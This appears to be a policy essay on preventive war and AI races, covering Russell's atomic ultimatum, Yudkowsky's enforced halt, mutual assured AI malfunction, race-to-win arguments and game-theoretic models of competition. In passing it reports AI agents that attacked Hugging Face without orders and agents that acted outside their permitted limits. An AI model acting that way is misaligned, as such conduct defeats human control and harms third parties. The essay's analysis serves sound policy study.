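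The argument for acting quickly, which falls under premise 4, was that the American monopoly would soon end. In a 1948 article, Russell listed six possible futures. He ranked a lasting division of the world between the two sides first, though he thought it unlikely, and an early war ending in American victory second. Blitz criticises him for never answering George Kennan, the American diplomat who argued in 1947 for patiently containing Soviet expansion. Kennan thought leaders who believed history was on their side were in no hurry, and that public threats could make it impossible for such leaders to back down.

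Perkins reconstructs from Russell's 1945 text the conditions under which a world government had the right to fight a state that refused to join. Persuasion had to have failed, and the government had to be democratic, able to win without exhausting itself, and aiming to make war rarer. Russell's conditions did not require asking the Russians, or the western Europeans whose cities he expected to be lost.

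Scholars still dispute whether all this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins says it does, in a conditional form. Blitz says that Russell proposed a threat to avoid a war, and points to the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that making a threat can have the best expected results even when carrying it out would not. Russell himself acknowledged the difficulty with this in 1959, when he told the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

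Russell gave conflicting accounts of his own record. In 1953 he called the claim that he had supported preventive atomic war "a Communist invention", but in a 1959 interview he said it was entirely true and he did not repent. In his autobiography he claimed to have forgotten the episode until Marseille published his letter about it in 1954. Perkins finds this hard to believe, since Russell had referred to the policy in print a year earlier, and suspects that the letter embarrassed him. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell made the proposal. He later called it "the worst thing" he ever said.

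Suppose an early war would have been a tenth as destructive as a late one, and that either Soviet acceptance of the ultimatum or an early victory would have ended the danger. The ultimatum would then have caused less expected destruction than waiting if the chance of refusal was less than ten times the chance of a late war. At Russell's odds of six to four, this holds even if refusal was certain. If the chance of a late war was only 5%, it holds only if the Soviets were more likely than not to accept.

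### What Washington decided

John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the atomic bomb, reportedly favored attacking the Soviet Union without an ultimatum. According to *Passing of a Great Mind*, Blair's 1957 obituary in *Life*, he thought that the world had become too small for independent nations and that world government was inevitable but could not come while Soviet communism ruled half the globe. Blair quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" By then the Soviets had atomic bombs, though few. The remark is second-hand, and Blitz traces later quotations of it back to Blair. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann himself forecast that by 1980 the globe would be "dangerously small" for the explosives people would be able to make.

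*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes officers who took a similar view. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reported that only offensive measures would generally work against a surprise atomic attack, and that the country should revise its definition of aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff bracketed those paragraphs when they sent the report to the White House, because a change of that size was for the president to decide, and Truman did not make it. In 1950 the commandant of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post. The same year the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that America should be willing to accept even "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disavowed his remarks.

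American leaders had good military reasons to refuse a first strike. The Harmon report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but would not break the people's will, and might unite them. A first strike would therefore have begun a long war without clearly ending the danger, which undermines the assumption in the sum above. Early American studies also predicted that the Soviets would avoid a major conflict for several years, so the planners' own forecast didn't support premise 1 in its urgent form.

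NSC 68, the secret policy paper of April 1950 that called for a large military build-up, gave other reasons against a surprise attack. It said that many Americans would find one repugnant and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". It also argued that many people, especially in western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make a stable order difficult to create afterwards, and that even victory would bring America little closer to winning the contest of ideas. This objection treats premise 5 as a practical matter, because a widely distrusted victor will struggle to run the peace.

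Eisenhower briefly reopened the question. In September 1953 he wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that if the arms race became an unbearable burden, Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment. In August 1954 he told reporters that preventive war had become impossible and that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

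### What the peace shows

Russell thought the war more likely than not, but it never came. The two sides divided much of the world between them, as he had hoped but not expected, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a nuclear war.

The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence against his forecast than it looks. Suppose someone in 1948 gave equal credence to two estimates of the chance of nuclear war over the next four decades, 60% and 10%. Peace was 2.25 times as likely under the lower estimate, so after four peaceful decades the person should still give the higher one 31%. The world also came close to war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when John F. Kennedy reportedly thought the odds of war were between one in three and even.

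Against near-certainty, peace counts for much more. If the grim view had put the chance of war at 95%, its credence would have dropped from 50% to about 5%. (The same reasoning would work less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to record the forecasts that came true. A war in the 1950s would have left plenty of historians.)

The record is most damaging to premise 4. Perkins concludes that Russell underestimated coexistence, the fourth alternative to a small war now, a large war later and submission. Russell had described it himself, and in 1948 even suggested that contact with the West might change Russia in about thirty years. He left out the value of waiting, which under containment allowed time for Soviet leaders to die and their successors to change their minds. In his autobiography, he argued that the West might have avoided the evils of the Cold War by following his advice.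 That may be so, but his own later doubts about whether Moscow would yield make the advice a poor bet.

### Striking a rogue data centre

Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* is closer to Russell's ultimatum than to the remarks attributed to von Neumann. It called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. It also called for a ceiling on computing power that would be lowered over time, and for tracking every specialised chip sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of these chips, the article argued, states should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike. It added that states should make clear that they rank preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and should accept some risk of such an exchange to maintain the halt.

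The plan differs in several ways from a company using its AI to burn its rivals' chips. States would publish the rule beforehand, which brings the plan closer to the lawful force that Yudkowsky contrasts with private violence. The rule would bind the countries that enforce it, as the Baruch Plan would have bound the United States. Many governments would have to agree, which makes it harder for one overconfident party to act alone. That protection lasts only if the members also decide together on each strike. If any member may bomb whatever it finds suspicious, the plan is again subject to the unilateralist's curse.

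Critics objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce that treaty. Defenders compared the proposal to the ban on biological weapons and asked whether a state that openly built such weapons could expect immunity because it had refused to sign. They added that diplomacy and sanctions would come first, as in the agreement that Scher and colleagues later drafted at MIRI. The comparison is less helpful for AI because governments don't yet recognise the danger of an AI catastrophe, whereas nearly all of them recognise the danger of biological weapons.

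Preventive force can also rest on poor intelligence. In 2002 the Bush administration declared that a greater threat made inaction riskier, even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. The next year the United States invaded Iraq over stockpiles of banned weapons that turned out not to exist. A high enough estimate of harm can make poor evidence look sufficient, and the harm feared from AI is the largest possible.

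Russell also relied on an opponent that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, while Yudkowsky's rule would apply to China, Russia and the United States. Air strikes on weapons programmes have not always led to war. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and neither went to war in response. Historians still argue about whether the first raid slowed Iraq's programme or drove it underground.

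### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of the data company Scale AI, start from what states will do rather than what they ought to agree on. They argue that a rival's rush to build superintelligence threatens a government's survival whether the rival loses control of its system or keeps control and uses it to dominate everyone else. The government therefore has reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Each side can foresee this, so each should hold back. The paper calls the result *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

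This reasoning depends on the belief that a lead in AI can become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. It hardly depends on a high baseline risk, because a government that thought AI perfectly controllable would still fear a rival who controlled it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this situation may be the default, and describes possible sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that the arrangement is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and can sabotage it. It is doubtful that either requirement would be met.

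It is unclear what should trigger a preventive strike, because AI improves gradually, without an unmistakable event like a nuclear explosion. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single step would give its owner dominance over rivals just one step behind. If they are right, no step clearly marks the time to strike. A government that strikes early will seem to be attacking ordinary industry, but waiting for certainty may mean acting too late.

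Poor visibility into rival projects makes this worse. Suppose one large project in twenty is really an attempt to rush to superintelligence, and that spies flag 80% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of every hundred projects, they will flag four dangerous ones and between nine and ten harmless ones, so about 70% of the sabotage will hit harmless projects. Inspections would improve these figures, but countries that are sabotaging each other may not want to admit each other's inspectors.

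Sabotage could also escalate into war. If each act carries a 2% chance of leading to war, ten acts carry about an 18% chance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that projects would be hardened until only missile threats could stop them, which would make the balance unstable. They also expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence by helping states find each other's submarines and giving leaders less time to decide. Political conditions have been getting worse too. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) interprets the current American administration's missile-defence plans and its abandonment of arms control as consistent with a bid for *escalation dominance*, the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict. It finds that no president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed such dominance was achievable or safe.

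*Superintelligence Strategy* offers partial answers. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to spell out the ladder of escalation in advance, as nuclear rivals did, and to develop cyberattacks that can stop a project without bombing it. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people, and want states to separate destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI and allow inspections. They argue that the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts their plan, because a state that tries for a monopoly will provoke its rivals. They forecast that an American crash programme would typically end in extreme escalation.

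This last reply is strong against people who want to race, but it does not show that the balance would hold. Nuclear deterrence worked partly because almost nobody launches a missile by accident, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without orders. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have had to decide within days whether the attack was a malfunction or the start of a deliberate escalation.

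### How much war risk a safer path could justify

The *TIME* proposal, by contrast, depends heavily on the baseline. Let b be the baseline risk from AI, f the fraction of it that an enforced halt would remove, and w the chance of nuclear war that enforcement would add. If the war would be as bad as the catastrophe, enforcement improves the odds of avoiding both as long as w is below

bf / (1 − b + bf)

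The table shows the largest increase in war risk that enforcement could justify. The last column covers a war only a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe.

| Baseline risk | Halt removes half of it | Halt removes a tenth of it | Halt removes half, war a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% | any |
| 90% | 82% | 47% | any |

Lowering the baseline from 90% to 10%, the AI researchers' median, cuts the acceptable war risk by a factor of about 15 in the second column and about 43 in the third. The severity of the war matters nearly as much. A war that left most people alive would be far better than extinction, which is a reason to use the last column. But the survivors might lose the institutions that enforce the halt, which would reduce f.

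One critic of the *TIME* article wrote that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99% but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. The formula is more favorable to the plan. At a 20% chance of doom, a halt that removed half the danger could justify up to 11 percentage points of added war risk, even if the war were as bad as extinction.

Whether the baseline risk justifies a halt to AI development enforced by military strikes depends on which state is threatened. For a small state without nuclear weapons, suppose the chance of defiance is one in ten, and the chance that a strike then leads to nuclear war is one in five. The threat adds a 2% risk of nuclear war. If the halt removes half the AI risk, the threat is justified at any baseline above about 4%. For a nuclear power, suppose both chances are one in two. The added risk is then 25%, and the baseline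 has to exceed 40%. Someone could therefore reasonably support enforcing the halt against most countries but not against China.

These chances also depend on what the other government believes. A government that shared Yudkowsky's estimate would shut down its own data centres without being threatened. Threats are needed only against governments that think the danger is small. Those governments would see a strike as ordinary aggression and be the most likely to retaliate. Someone who puts the baseline at 90% should therefore expect a higher w for states that put it at 5%. Persuading those states that the danger is large would lower the risk of war more than a better air force would.

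## Racing to build it first

A government that can neither persuade its rivals to stop nor safely threaten them could try to build superintelligence before they do. According to the *race-to-win argument*, whichever party is the most careful should do this.

1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever we do.
2. It would be safer if we built it than if a rival did.
3. Our joining the race will barely change how fast or how carefully the others work.
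4. If we get ahead, we can spend the lead on safety.

People who argue for racing to build advanced AI first seldom think of themselves as gambling. In their view, rivals are already risking everyone's life, and a careful developer who joins the race is only trying to reduce that risk. They take the baseline to be the risk if a rival wins, so the higher it is, the more a careful developer seems able to reduce it.

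### The careful company and the free world

The company version of this argument is a common reason for building frontier AI despite fearing it. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen even without him. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for companies that care about safety to be among those building it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25%.

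The best-known national version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also stated the fourth premise explicitly, arguing that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment. He thought Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

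Later that year a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. By September 2026 Donald Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this line in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as part of a narrative they want to resist.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing, list three other common arguments for it. If aligned AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, it is better to have it sooner. Researchers may also need powerful systems, as objects of study and as assistants, to learn how to align them, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. And if AI begins to speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a very large one.

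### When joining lowers the odds

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of survival if a careful party wins the race and a 30% chance if a rival wins. If the careful party joins and has a 40% chance of winning, the overall chance of survival is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30%, or 38%, which is eight percentage points higher than if it stays out.

Suppose the extra competition makes both sides hurry, which lowers the chance of survival by ten percentage points whoever wins. The overall chance of survival is then 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 20%, or 28%, which is worse than the 30% from staying out. Joining would break even if hurrying lowered the chance of survival by eight points. At ten points, the careful party would need a better than even chance of winning to justify joining.

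A company can also easily believe the second premise about itself. If two companies each think survival is 50% likely under their own system and 30% under the other's, at least one of them is wrong. Perhaps both are, and the chance is 40% either way. Joining the race then has no benefit to offset the loss of care, and the chance of survival falls from 40% to 30%.

A very high estimate of the risk further weakens the second premise, that it matters who builds the technology first. If survival is 5% likely when a rival wins and 7% likely when the careful party does, a 40% chance of the careful party winning raises the probability of survival by 0.8 percentage points. The argument for racing best fits the views of people who think alignment is difficult but that care makes a large difference to it, which describes Anthropic's public position better than MIRI's.

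The fourth premise could make up for some of the lost safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A careful winner with a lead of that length would start with a 60% risk of catastrophe, including the ten points added by competition. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, six months brings it down to 57%, and the overall chance of survival is 29%, still below the 30% from staying out. If research halves the risk each year, six months brings it down to 42%, and the overall chance rises to 35%. Racing to gain time for safety research makes sense only if that research can reduce the risk very quickly.

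The case for racing also depends on the leader keeping its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies' security is generally rated at two or three on a five-level scale, on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival that can copy the finished system doesn't have to build its own. Racing also gives safety researchers less time to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. If development runs twice as fast, they have half as long.

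They also argue that much safety work consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which is useful only to a developer that can stop if it is. A developer that has decided it must not fall behind loses most of the benefit of testing.

### Why a narrow lead makes everyone careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of how competition reduces care. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's care level is the probability that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

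A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses care s, the second team can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore lets the leader win only if s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full care if Δ is larger than e.

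When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses the same level of care, μ/(ne), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster in the two cases. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution gains a team as much ground as the difference in capability between the strongest possible team and the weakest. When μ is 4, that difference is worth four times as much as dropping every precaution.

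| Race | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 4 | 20% | 45% |

The danger is greater when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when cutting corners counts for more than skill. Surprisingly, it is also greater when teams know how close their rivals are. A team with that information has to cut its precautions to match its nearest rival, whereas a team without it cuts them only to suit the average case.

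The teams gain nothing as a group from being careless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, notes that every firm still has an equal chance of winning when one averages over capabilities. The firms all take the extra risk and end up in the same relative positions.

The model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a leader who is far enough ahead takes full care. But safety also depends on enmity. A lead of 0.4 gives 80% care when enmity is 0.5 but only 40% when it is 1. A government that speeds up while telling its citizens that the other side's victory would end freedom may widen its lead but raise enmity enough to cancel the safety benefit. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of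 losing control of AI.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot leave the race or agree on a limit, so the model can't show whether a party should join. It does show that the third premise is doubtful, because each entrant changes how much care the others take, even if that entrant is the most careful.

### The race as a matter of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the racers' main beliefs about superintelligence and argue that those beliefs make a race self-defeating. The national argument for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act mainly to survive. Katzke and Futerman think three dangers follow from these assumptions.

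One danger of racing is war, because rivals have reason to disable the project before it is finished, as *Superintelligence Strategy* also argues. A racing state could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what it was building, but then it would have no reason to race against them. It could also avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, but that is hardly possible when the work needs enormous data centres. Rivals might also hold off if they thought they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close, and the racing state would have no lead to use for safety work. Espionage makes this worse for the leader. If rivals can steal the research, they keep pace, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

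Another risk of racing is loss of control. Gradual improvement would let other states follow closely and keep a rough balance, so only a very rapid jump in ability would give one state a decisive military advantage. But a rapid jump is also when existing control methods are most likely to fail, and it would leave little time to develop new ones. A state that is more confident of gaining a decisive advantage should therefore also expect a higher risk of losing control.

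The last danger is to constitutional government in the winning country. Whoever controlled a system able to defeat every foreign army could also use it to defeat domestic opposition. Even if the project were meant to save democracy, building it in haste and secrecy would leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma* rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

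With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than one-ninth (about 11%) sure that its rival will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections need not be perfect. The threshold depends entirely on the payoffs, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this by starting from payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept and revising them in three steps. The last column shows how sure a state would need to be that its rival will hold back before holding back itself.

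| Payoffs to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It is left behind | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | no level is enough |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | no level is enough |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
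| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their numbers matters. The order determines whether the situation is a trust dilemma, but a government choosing what to do also needs to know how much trust is enough, which depends on how large the numbers are.

The table also shows that proving a mutual race would be terrible doesn't give anyone a reason to stop. A lower value for racing alone or a higher value for mutual restraint would change the best choice. People who want to talk a government out of racing should therefore focus on what happens if it wins, and most obviously on the risk of losing control of its own system, because that risk remains when the rival drops out.

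Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that would race despite the risk. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. If it cares only about its own survival, it builds. But if it put the chance of losing control at 50%, it should hold back unless China were more than 50% likely to build one. A high risk from the technology itself is thus a reason not to race, because the racer would run that risk too.

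### How bad a catastrophe has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the 2026 paper whose "preemption" world appeared in the first section, puts conditions on this reasoning. In its model, two states each choose whether to pause or race. Racing makes a state faster but gives its system a 15% chance of escaping control, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. A safe win is worth 1, total defeat is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Earlier race models, including that of Armstrong and colleagues, did not allow a catastrophe to be worse than defeat.

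For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with fairly little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas give three ranges for C. If C is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

For a government that believes the danger is extinction, it doesn't seem extreme to think the gap between defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the limits are about 0.8 and 5.9. Persuading each side that defeat would be tolerable therefore makes a pause easier, as lower enmity does in the older model.

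When one state is well ahead, pausing can be its best choice, but the trailing state may still race. Suppose the leader has a 95% chance of winning if both race or both pause. It then does better by pausing whatever the trailing state does. The trailing state can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 19% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will do so unless C is above about 3.9. The paper calls this "subversion". It resembles the gambles of trailing firms, and it limits how safely a leader can use its lead to pause.

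In this model, raising a race's baseline risk of catastrophe from 15% to 50% makes an agreement to pause easier to keep and makes it worse to be the only state keeping it. Mutual pausing is then stable for any catastrophe at least as bad as defeat. But a state whose rival races should pause only if C is above about 73, because the model assumes that a state willing to take more risk also gains more speed.

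*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a simpler game with a similar middle range. Each of two players develops either safely or unsafely throughout. If both are safe, they earn 59 each. If only one is safe, that player earns 5.4 and the unsafe player earns 121.6 unless disaster strikes. If both are unsafe, they earn 68 each unless disaster strikes. Both players race when the chance of disaster is below 51.5%, and both develop safely when it is above 92.1%. In between, either pattern is stable.

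That upper limit exists only because a disaster in this game ruins the player who caused it and spares the other. If a disaster ruined both, the careful player would also lose the 5.4 when one happened, and racing would be the better answer to a racing rival at any level of risk. The third premise follows the same arithmetic, since someone who is sure that rivals will race, and that one more racer adds no danger, loses nothing by joining, however high the risk.

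Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what. They consider such certainty unrealistic because a state's own behaviour affects what its opponent expects and therefore does. That is fair, but a government could act on a strong suspicion, and in their final table racing is the better choice whenever a state is less than 33% confident that its opponent won't race.

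### Distrust, inspection and the fear of tyranny

The racers' most direct reply is that the other side can't be trusted. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that shortly afterwards Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and said that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

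Rendall and colleagues doubt that China's government is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence. The US isn't racing consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If neither government is fully racing, a highly public American programme could start the race it was meant to win. Pivotal plans carry a similar danger.

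This is good evidence against the claim that Beijing has decided to race, but weaker evidence against the claim that somebody will build superintelligence, because Chinese companies could do so for commercial reasons without a government programme. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pact between the United States and China would delay superintelligence by only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

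Inspection is the usual answer to distrust, but it often fails. Katzke and Futerman explain that arms treaties are rare partly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. The problem is worst when a weapon looks like civilian equipment and is used throughout the economy, as is true of AI in general. They think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

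That distinction looks less clear in 2026, when companies use the largest data centres to train the products they sell. An inspector could find such a training run but would struggle to tell whether it was for a product or a bid for dominance. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting all large training runs, though this also stops useful ones.

Perhaps the strongest reply is that it matters who would rule afterwards. So far the example has counted survival under a rival as equal to survival under the careful party. Suppose a racer values survival under the rival at only a fraction v of survival under the careful party, because the rival is a dictatorship that would never give up power. Staying out is then worth 30v. With the ten-point penalty, joining is worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20v, or 16 + 12v, which is better than staying out whenever v is below about 0.89.

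So even a modest preference for one's own side reverses the result, although joining still lowers humanity's chance of survival from 30% to 28%. Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about racing if one cares much more about who wins. The physicist Arthur Compton took the other extreme when asked about the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, saying it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

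The same calculation applies within the winner's own country. If the careful party's victory also put a handful of people permanently in charge, its value would fall too, and only the ratio between the values of the two futures would matter. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power weakens the case for racing mainly by bringing those values closer together. A supporter of racing can answer that a democracy at least starts with courts and elections. That is a real advantage, though a secret crash programme seems unlikely to preserve it.

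Rendall and colleagues suggest steps that don't depend on trust. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to align AI has reason to share the method. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the worked example, sharing alignment research would directly raise the 30%. If it rose to 40%, staying out would beat the original 38% from joining, even if competition did no harm. A racer can reply that the best research comes from working at the frontier, and that a party that stays out will have less to share.

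### What the companies have done

Anthropic has changed its own rules in a way the race models would predict. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate ones. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

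In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes care in proportion to its lead, and the new policy comes close to making this a rule. Someone who accepts the race-to-win argument can defend the policy, since a careful company that stops while level with its rivals gives up its influence and slows nobody else. But the change also counts against the third premise, because if competition has made Anthropic promise less caution, competition from Anthropic has presumably done the same to others.

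In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

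Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Musk posted, "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. Trump said the United States was leading China and everyone else and would continue to.

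The companies quickly matched the least demanding part of the proposal, admitting outside evaluators, which doesn't slow anyone down. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to hold back a model for a set period if the other did the same. Still, outside evaluators could give each company better grounds for believing what the other said about its work, and so supply some of the confidence that cooperation in a trust dilemma requires.

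In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it suspended other training and tool-using work on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Both pauses followed incidents in which its agents had acted outside their permitted limits. A leading company will therefore sometimes pause part of its work while its competitors carry on, which contradicts the strongest form of the premise that nobody else will slow down. The pauses don't show that a company would stop for long over a danger that had not yet embarrassed it, and they aren't evidence of what developers in China would do.

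*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from Amodei's proposal and models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. The *hazard*, or rate at which catastrophe strikes, depends on how far AI is ahead of safety research. At low hazards the firms tend to race, and at intermediate ones both racing and pacing are stable. A higher hazard, faster safety research and more patience all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises linearly, the firms can still get stuck racing even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI does at full speed, because each expects the other to race.

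In this model's pacing equilibrium, firms that are level with each other both pause if AI is only moderately beyond what safety research can handle, and both race if it is too far beyond. The pause that Amodei wants is therefore easier to sustain early, while the gap is small, than after the danger has become obvious to everyone.
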